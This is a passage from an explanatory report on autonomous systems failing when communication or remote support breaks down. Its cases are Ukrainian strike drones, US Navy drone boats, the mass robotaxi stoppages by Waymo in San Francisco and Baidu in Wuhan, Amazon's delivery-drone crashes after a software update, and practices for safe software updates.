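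The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor. They also raised the maximum height at which its visual odometry worked from 30 m to 300 m. It had at first failed higher up because the view contained too few distinct features. Ingenuity had a similar problem over sand.

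Soldiers from Ukraine's SBU security service found that Altius drones from the American company Anduril crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The reported facts do not show whether jamming, on-board software or a mechanical fault was responsible.

### When an order to stop cannot arrive

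In NORDA's test, the pilot released the drone to dive at the moving car and took back control just before impact, so the car was never hit. This safeguard, which protected the driver, depends on a working radio link. In combat, the software is mainly meant to keep guiding the drone after the link fails, when the pilot can no longer take back control.

Drones with on-board guidance used in Ukraine are programmed to continue the attack when they lose their link, whereas a civil drone usually holds its position, returns or lands. For example, the maker of the Kolibri FPV drone advertises that the drone will finish its approach without contact once the operator has confirmed the attack, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.

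Bondar's report describes human oversight as the operator's ability to override the software. The operator loses that ability when the link is lost. The only human check left is the decision made before the handover, and its value depends on how much can change afterwards. NORDA's early modules could control the last 400 m of the flight, and later ones the last 2 km. At an assumed 20 m/s, this increases the time without a human check from 20 seconds to 100. A drone that flies 160 km at 100 km/h before it picks a vehicle may be on its own for more than an hour and a half, and by then different vehicles will be on the road.

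An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also warns that a system error on a 200 km flight without an operator could make the drone endanger its own side's troops or civilians. The expert expects operators to remain necessary for at least the medium term.

Software can also influence the decision before the handover. The Kolibri module draws a rectangle around each possible target, and a product manager at the company says it highlights things the pilot might otherwise miss. This could prevent mistakes by a tired pilot, but it could also lead the pilot to approve what the software has marked without looking closely, especially when the picture is breaking up and time is short.

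The best argument for on-board guidance comes from comparing it with the drone a soldier would otherwise fly. Jamming can make an ordinary explosive drone crash out of control, and it may land anywhere. Even without jamming, the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, according to CSIS, and in that time a car at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 m. A drone that processes its own images avoids this delay. If it also needs fewer attempts per target, fewer explosives miss. Guided weapons under human control have also often hit the wrong place and killed innocent people, according to The New York Times.

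The argument against on-board guidance is that a strike may become wrong after the link is lost. A soldier may surrender, a civilian may approach, or the pilot may realise that the target is an ambulance. A pilot with a working link can break off the attack, but a drone that has lost contact will hit the object it was given, and hitting it accurately makes the mistake worse. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign objects most strongly to drones that select targets by themselves, because no person has approved the particular target, even at the start.

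A higher success rate supports the first argument but does not address the second, because a hit on a vehicle that the pilot would have spared still counts as a success. The public figures do not show how often pilots with a working link call off an attack in its last seconds, or why. A short autonomous approach to an object that a person has just confirmed removes little protection if pilots almost never do this, but the loss is serious if they do it regularly. The figures also omit how often guided drones hit something other than the confirmed object, which the Lancet-3 footage shows can happen.

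The case for autonomy is strongest for a flight of a few seconds towards a clearly identified military vehicle with nobody else nearby, and much weaker for a long flight that ends with the software selecting the target. Both would appear under "AI guidance" in the ministry's statistics on successful strikes.

### US Navy drone boats

Tests of drone boats off California in 2025 are a useful comparison because there was no enemy. In July, one boat in a US Navy test stopped unexpectedly. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reports that while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the first on its starboard side, jumped over its deck and fell back into the water. Asia Times reports that the American company Saronic built the stalled boat and its rival BlackSea built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off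 California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

Stopping is a natural fallback for a boat because it can float while it waits for help, but it is safe only if other vessels notice the boat and steer around it. The problem in this test required two failures, with one boat stopping and the other not avoiding it. A trial with a single boat could not have revealed the second failure.

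In another test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that quotes a longer account, seems to describe the same test. Support vessels were towing the drone boats out with their engines in neutral, and the autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were far enough from shore. TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise in May that year, and that sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths.

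These reports have the opposite bias to the Ukrainian success figures. Reuters learned of the collision from leaked videos and insiders, and successful trials rarely make the news, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports. Causes are easier to find in tests, because engineers can examine the boats and their records afterwards. When a drone disappears near the front, its crew often cannot tell whether jamming, enemy fire or its own software brought it down. The Navy's boats failed without any reported jamming, so ordinary software faults may also explain some of the losses that crews in Ukraine blame on jamming.

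## Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan: cars that stopped when support failed

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. When it can't continue, it usually stops, as the Navy's drone boat did, but a stopped car blocks traffic. In San Francisco in December 2025, and again in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, many robotaxis from a single company stopped in one evening, although each car had its own sensors and driving computer. Many of the cars in San Francisco were waiting for remote staff to answer a request. The cause in Wuhan is still not public.

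### What runs in the car and what people add

The San Francisco cars belong to Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that each car has laser scanners, radar and cameras, and that its software compares their readings with detailed maps loaded in advance. The car steers and brakes by itself, so ordinary driving does not depend on a remote server.

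Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a robotaxi requests remote assistance when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and usually continues once it has an answer. Remote advice demands much less of the radio link than remote steering would, because a delay of a second or two does no harm. But the car may stand still until the answer comes.

Waymo does not distinguish learned from hand-written software in its accounts of the blackout. A neural network would typically recognise an unlit traffic light in a camera image, but people chose the two rules that mattered most that day. The car had to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and in some cases it had to ask a person for confirmation. Waymo introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

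About 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, or about 36 cars per person. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. In DARPA's underground contest, a single supervisor was a bottleneck even with a handful of robots.

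### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reports, and many traffic lights went dark. Three days later, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

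The city's transport agency gave the commission its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo and describes them in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), published by Mass Transit. The table combines the three sources.

| Time | Event | Source |
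|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | City |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer | Waymo |
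| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown; a Waymo car blocks the way of a later crew | City |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the Chinatown car | City |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak | City |
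| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear | Chronicle |

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in the rest, fewer than 64. CBS News reported that 63 cars stopped in intersections. This seems to be the same count described differently, although Waymo's figure includes cars parked out of the way.

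The on-board software handled most dark junctions. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But the 829 cars made 1,593 long stops, almost two per car, in streets that were already jammed.

The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, but the city had records of at least four. The agency considers its figures a clear undercount because staff were busy with more urgent work. The fire department alone received 58% more calls than on an average day.

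### A broken connection or a long queue

Waymo's explanation changed over the first few days. On Sunday it said the scale of the outage had made cars wait longer than usual to confirm the state of intersections. On Monday a spokesperson blamed the delays on the outage's scale "and its impact on local connectivity" (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Several outside experts already suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In Tuesday's blog post, the company instead described a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. In its January filing to the commission, it gave the same explanation and did not mention connectivity.

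The later account fits the evidence better. A car without a connection cannot send a request, so the surge in requests suggests that most cars were still connected. However, a poor connection could have slowed each answer and worsened the backlog. CBS News reported in March that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed, but a summary of the same hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded only the surge in requests as Waymo's explanation. Waymo has not published its response times or connection records, which could show how much each problem contributed.

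Waymo was also slow to release the number of stops. At a conference before the commission on 9 January, it treated the number as confidential and said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the total three weeks later, but not where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

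### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

Support staff can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal evening the cars send 8 a minute, and hardly any car waits. During a blackout they send 20, so the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. If the staff answer requests in the order they arrive, the next car will wait 30 minutes.

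The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 8 a minute, the staff shorten the queue by only 2 a minute, so clearing it takes two and a half hours. A similar effect may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars on the road still had to reach a parking place or the depot, often past traffic lights that were out.

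Waiting cars can create new requests, because a car stuck behind another may also need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that pictures of the jams showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suspected that companies in this industry have poor systems for deciding which request to answer first. If five cars stand in a line and the staff answer the four at the back first, none of those four can move until somebody helps the car at the front.

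As a backup, police and fire dispatchers could call a Waymo hotline to have a car removed, but Waymo told the March hearing that the same surge had also delayed its answers on that line. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. This was a common-cause failure because the blackout both stranded the cars and delayed their removal.

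There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an earlier emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### What Waymo changed

A queue like this stops growing if the company doubles its staff or the cars send half as many requests. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer checks. Waymo's system also now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond before a long queue forms.

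Both are sensible fixes for what happened in December, but neither makes the cars fully independent of the network. A car still has to receive the blackout marking over the network. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service together, and a car that lost its connection before the marking arrived would have to make decisions using its old information.

Having cars ask for confirmation less often also removes a check on their decisions. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams would not have happened if Waymo had let the cars proceed without confirmation. That change would mostly remove a delay if remote staff almost always answer "go", but it could cause crashes if they regularly stop cars from making mistakes such as driving into cross traffic. Waymo has not published how often staff prevent such mistakes. It told the commission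 that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help had been necessary.

California's 2018 rules required a link that reports the car's location and status and lets passengers talk to a remote operator, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo itself chose to have its cars wait for confirmation at some dark signals. The rules therefore explain little about why the cars stopped, though Riggs also blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection.

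### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, and Wuhan is one of its main cities. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police there began receiving reports of its cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

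One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors could open, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

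Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily (2026), pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person, who also mentioned a network fault and said it was fine to get out. But according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, a different passenger told reporters that the emergency calls kept cutting off and that it took more than 20 to reach the company. Like Waymo's hotline, Baidu's support line seems to have been hardest to reach when the most people needed it.

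The city's transport bureau said on 2 April that an investigation had begun and that officials would publish the results. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. The explanations in circulation therefore vary widely in reliability.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| "System failure" | Wuhan police | A preliminary official judgement that names no particular part |
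| Network fault | An automated message in a car; customer service staff | What the company told passengers that night |
| Broken communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | An expert's inference from so many cars stopping at once |
| Fault in the cloud system | Chinese news reports | Not traced to any published investigation |
| A safety self-check that stopped the cars | An unnamed industry source | Might explain why they stopped, but not what triggered the check |

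Zhu's explanation is plausible. The computers in over a hundred cars are unlikely to break down in one evening by chance, so the failures probably had a common cause. It could have been a lost link, a failed central service, or a faulty software or map update sent to many cars. Apollo Go had already suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault. Lu's car left the carriageway once the emergency system responded, which suggests that it could still move. But a remote operator may have driven it, so this does not show whether its driving software was working.

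If the link did fail, the cars' fallback was badly chosen. A car whose sensors and steering still work can reach the next exit or hard shoulder without a remote server. Zhu thought affected cars should ideally pull over. A car that has lost its sensors may have no better option than to stop in its lane, so engineers need separate fallbacks for a lost link and for lost sensors.

### China's freeze on new permits

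China responded by suspending new autonomous driving permits across the industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to conduct safety reviews. Companies could not expand their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities during the suspension, but Baidu's rivals kept their existing services running.

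The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits allowed the company Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, people saw Apollo Go cars from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August passengers could book rides again in three outer districts, though FintecDaily reported that people in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

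Restarting service in quieter districts reduces the harm if many cars stop at once, but it does not show that Baidu has removed the fault. On 18 August Apollo Go updated its risk notice, which lists network failure, lost communication, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. A week later, lawmakers began considering a draft road safety law under which the manufacturer would be held responsible for traffic violations committed while a car drives itself. If the manufacturer disputed that its system was responsible, it would have to prove that the system was not.

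### Why stopping is safe for one car and dangerous for a fleet

A car that is unsure about a junction usually does less harm by waiting than by guessing. Other drivers can go around it, and a ten-minute stop does limited damage. The robotics professor Rodney Brooks made the same point after the blackout, but added that a few robotaxis stopped together at a busy intersection look dangerous to other drivers.

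The stops are not independent. Suppose each lane of a two-lane street has a 1% chance of containing a stopped robotaxi when an ambulance arrives. If the two cars stop for unrelated reasons, the chance that they block both lanes is 1 in 10,000. If both stop because the same traffic light is dark and both wait in the same queue for help, the chance is close to 1 in 100. A safety argument based on one car at a time does not account for this difference.

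Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppages during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The timeline supports his view, because any reduction before 5 p.m. would have left fewer cars to join the queue. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, after which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. He wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and suggests disaster drills with city officials.

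Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, rejected the idea that a blackout is a rare event, since California often loses power. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge. The scale was unusual but not hard to imagine. Requests should grow roughly with the number of cars multiplied by the number of unlit traffic lights each car meets, so Waymo could probably have used its records from smaller outages to estimate when its staff would fall behind.

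Smith has argued for years that the industry standard needs a minimum requirement for the *minimal risk condition*, the engineering term for the stable state that a self-driving car should reach when it cannot finish a trip. His reason is that a car standing in a live traffic lane may satisfy the term without being safe. Under the standard, a "level 4" car must reach this condition without a human driver, whereas a "level 3" car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that waits for remote help by pausing in a lane where a human driver would not.

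Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address. It noted that its cars had recognised the large majority of dark signals and that it had already made changes. At the March hearing, however, it apologised for being so hard to reach. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency director, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

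### What California now requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, but had begun work on them long before the blackout. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car by hand. Local officials can also close an area to robotaxis electronically, after which the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

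The rules also distinguish remote drivers, who drive the car and need a special permit, from remote assistants. Assistants only advise the car and need an ordinary driving licence, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The DMV's announcement mentions training, which would have left the assistants just as outnumbered in December. It mentions no minimum number of assistants per car and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer.

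Companies must now report each time a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. These reports will make mass stoppages easier to study, but they cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. Over 96% of Waymo's long stops on 20 December ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count, however long the car had blocked the road. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but San Francisco says it cannot get the details because Waymo claims they are confidential.

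The new emergency rules had their first large test after three days, on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Stalled Waymo cars again added to heavy traffic jams. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on lessons from its rides. Because the trigger this time was a crowd rather than a power cut, the December repairs for dark traffic signals would have helped little.

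The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it can now also restrict where and when the company operates and how many cars it uses. On 11 November it barred Waymo from California's freeways for a different fault. The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

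To address mass stoppages more directly, San Francisco had asked the utilities commission to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with local agencies and update them as the fleets grow. Koopman and Cummings similarly want extra permit requirements above a certain fleet size. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules left the commission's separate requirements unchanged. In August the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company will expand gradually. The city's transport agency had observed that companies cooperate most when a permit decision is pending, so the approval may have weakened its position.

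Cummings wants federal rules on remote operation, including a requirement for backup staff in case of a catastrophic failure. In May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety law for self-driving vehicles, and the SELF DRIVE Act, which would create one, was a draft. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city took its concerns about Waymo to Washington in July.

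## Amazon's delivery drones: a software update that made a sensor less reliable

A faulty software update is the official explanation for two drone crashes in Oregon, and one possible explanation for the stoppage in Wuhan. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their motors in mid-air, four minutes apart, at the company's test range in Pendleton. No report mentions that either drone lost its communications link or its position. The software that wrongly registered a landing ran on board, as it would on any flight.

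The MK30 weighs about 35 kg and flies up to 7.5 miles (12 km) from its base, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It takes off on six propellers, cruises on wings, drops its package from about 4 m and flies home to land, all autonomously. Much of its outside help comes before take-off, when, Amazon says, a central system models the delivery area and plans a route around known buildings and power lines. The company does not say which on-board software it trained on data. The rule that failed at Pendleton stops the motors once the drone has landed. Engineers normally write this kind of rule by hand.

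### Two landings that never happened

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and was back above its asphalt pad when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m) over a taxiway. Without air resistance, an object would fall 66 m in 3.7 seconds and land at about 130 km/h.

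The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The quotation comes from RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record for one of the two drones. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that both drones had wrongly registered a landing.

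Sources disagree about whether it rained that day. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the false readings came from the lidar, a laser sensor that measured height, after the update had made it more prone to errors in rain. Bloomberg also reported light rain that morning, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

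Both accounts could be true. The NTSB record lists visual flying conditions, which light rain often allows. The weather entries in NTSB records can also come from a different place and time than the accident. For another MK30 crash, at Pendleton in February 2025, NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) used an observation made a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident. Such a record could miss a short shower, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

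Rain is a plausible cause. A lidar sends a pulse of light downwards and times the echo. An echo from the ground 66 m below takes about 440 billionths of a second to return, while one from a raindrop half a metre below the drone takes about 3 billionths. A drop blocks only part of the beam, so the sensor may receive both echoes, and its software needs a rule for choosing between them. If engineers make the sensor accept fainter echoes, perhaps to measure dark asphalt better, it will also accept more echoes from raindrops. DroneDJ says the update increased the lidar's sensitivity, which would fit this explanation, but neither Amazon nor the NTSB seems to have published the change itself.

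### The missing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in at touchdown. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, its software confirmed a landing only if at least two of these three sensors indicated one. If the lidar had falsely indicated a landing while both prongs were still extended, the software would have kept the motors running. If each sensor wrongly indicated a landing on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two would do so on about three flights in a million. The true rate would be higher because something like ice could jam both prongs at once.

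The MK30 has no squat switches, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that having them as a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, but she would not describe how the drone senses its height.

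Amazon's argument has some merit, since switches can fail too and are less useful on a drone that no longer has to land in customers' gardens. But the argument is weaker for this fault, because a working switch does not depend on height software, light or rain, and an update to the lidar would not have affected it.

Other checks besides the switches could have protected the drones. If a drone is 66 m up and its lidar reads zero a moment later, the change is far too fast to be real, and a test like the one that state estimators use on satellite fixes would reject the reading. A barometer would also show that the drone was still high. The rule for stopping the motors should demand much stronger evidence than the rule for keeping them running, because stopping them in flight makes the drone fall, while stopping them late after a landing only leaves the propellers spinning for a few extra seconds.

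### What Amazon changed

Amazon continued customer deliveries for a month after the crashes. It paused them on 17 January 2025 to change the software, and told GeekWire that the crashes were not the primary reason. Its stated reason was dust around Phoenix, which could disturb an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, cause a false height reading. No public record shows that the December update, which made the drone perform worse in rain, was an attempt to fix the dust problem.

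On 12 March the FAA approved a test plan covering many software updates, including changes to height sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Deliveries resumed that spring. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

The crashes are also evidence that testing worked. FLYING reports that Amazon was testing the upgrade at its closed range, and the company said it expects crashes there because it pushes the aircraft past their limits. Customers' drones were probably still running the older version, and if so, Amazon found the fault before it could hurt anyone outside the company.

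No published account blames a later MK30 crash on a false landing. In the February 2025 test, a drone struck a cart, came to rest, then took off again without a command and crashed, but the NTSB blamed the failure to stay clear of the cart. Fox Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building* describes a February 2026 crash whose cause Amazon was still investigating. In November 2026, a drone in Michigan rose into a fibre-optic cable after a delivery and came down on a garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that federal authorities are investigating. Another MK30 had clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, a year before the Michigan crash.

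Amazon now says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, a fault that affects one flight in a million would appear about every five and a half months. The lack of a known repeat is therefore decent evidence that the repair worked, although outsiders cannot see false readings that the other sensors overrode.

### Better on average, worse in the rain

In engineering, a *regression* is a change that breaks something that used to work. A regression can be hard to find because the same change may improve most flights. The table gives an invented example in which an update halves the overall rate of false landings but makes them 20 times as common in rain.

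| Weather | Share of flights | False landings, old version | False landings, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rain | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All flights | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

In 1,000 test flights with the same mix of weather, only 20 take place in rain, and there is a 96% chance that none of them shows the fault. Amazon reports that the MK30 had made 5,166 test flights by the spring of 2025. If 2% of those, or about 103, had been in rain and none had failed, the failure rate in rain could still have been nearly 3%.

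The Pendleton fault may have been easier to find than the one in the table. Two drones failed within four minutes, which suggests the fault was common in that morning's conditions. If rain was the trigger, a few flights through artificial rain might have revealed it, while thousands more in dry air would not have.

Engineers have four main defences against regressions, and each misses something:

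- **Regression tests** repeat all the old tests on the new version. They work best if the new version has to pass separately in rain, dust, darkness and so on, because an average can hide a failure. They cannot cover a condition that nobody has thought of.
- **Replay** feeds recorded sensor data from earlier flights to the new software, so a single rainy flight can test every later version. But if the new version would have steered differently, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the drone would have seen. And if the update changes how the lidar itself picks out an echo, a recording of heights is useless. The engineers need the raw echoes.
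- **Staged release** gives the update to a few devices first, often after a period in shadow mode. This limits the damage from a common fault. In the invented example, 50 drones making 20 flights each would have only a 5% chance of showing the fault, and a release in a dry month would have even less.
- **Returning to the previous version** works if the old software can still read the data and settings that the new one has changed. It cannot repair a drone that has already fallen.

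### What disconnection adds

A delivery drone returns to its base after every flight, so staff can inspect it, update it or ground it. A device that is out of contact for months may miss several versions. A patch that contains only the differences between versions 6 and 7 won't work on a device still running version 3, so the manufacturer has to supply the patches in between or the complete software. If ten old versions are still in use, it also has to test ten upgrades.

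Releasing an update in stages works badly without a link because it depends on reports from the first devices to receive the update. If ten of the first 100 stop reporting afterward, the operator can't tell whether the update broke them or they are out of range.

Maps go out of date too, sometimes within hours. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area at 6:58 a.m. and found no obstruction, workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The next scan was due around midday.

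The second drone took off at 9:56, seven minutes after the first collision, and was lost near the crane less than two minutes later. The record does not show when Amazon learned of the first crash or whether the drones' sensors detected the crane, although Amazon had used construction cranes in its tests that spring. These drones had a base that could have warned them, but a vehicle without a link has only its stored map and its sensors, so its software should treat an old map as less reliable than a new one.

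### A safe update, step by step

An update can also fail because the power runs out halfway through, or because someone has tampered with the file. Three sets of public standards deal with these problems. The Update Framework (TUF) is a general specification for distributing software securely, and Uptane adapts it for cars. SUIT, short for Software Updates for Internet of Things, is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A typical safe update combines their rules with a common way of arranging a device's storage:

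1. The manufacturer writes a *manifest*, a short file that gives the update's version number, the hardware it is for, its size and its digest. A digest is a kind of checksum that an attacker cannot practically match with a different file. The manufacturer signs the manifest with a secret key.
2. The device checks the signature with a matching public key that it already holds.
3. It checks that the update suits its hardware and has a higher version number than the installed software. Without this check, an attacker could supply an old version with a genuine signature and a known security hole.
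4. It copies the new software into a second storage slot and leaves the old version untouched in the first. If the power fails, the device restarts with the old version and tries again.
5. It calculates the digest of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest.
6. While the vehicle is parked, the device tells its start-up program to try the second slot once, then restarts.
7. The new software tests the memory, the sensors and the connections between computers. If everything works, it marks itself as good, and the second slot becomes the default.
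8. If the new software crashes or never marks itself as good, a timer restarts the device, and the start-up program returns to the first slot.

Steps 3 and 8 conflict because the automatic return in step 8 installs an older version of the software, which step 3 rejects. Designers can resolve this by letting the device raise its lowest acceptable version only after the new software has been shown to work. Any security hole in the old version stays open until then.

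None of these steps would have caught the Pendleton fault. A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't show that the software works, and Amazon's own engineers had presumably approved this one. A drone with a rain fault would start normally on a dry pad, pass its self-test and mark the new version as good. Automatic return to the previous version protects against software that fails early and visibly, which is still very valuable on a device that nobody can reach.

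### Withdrawing a stolen key

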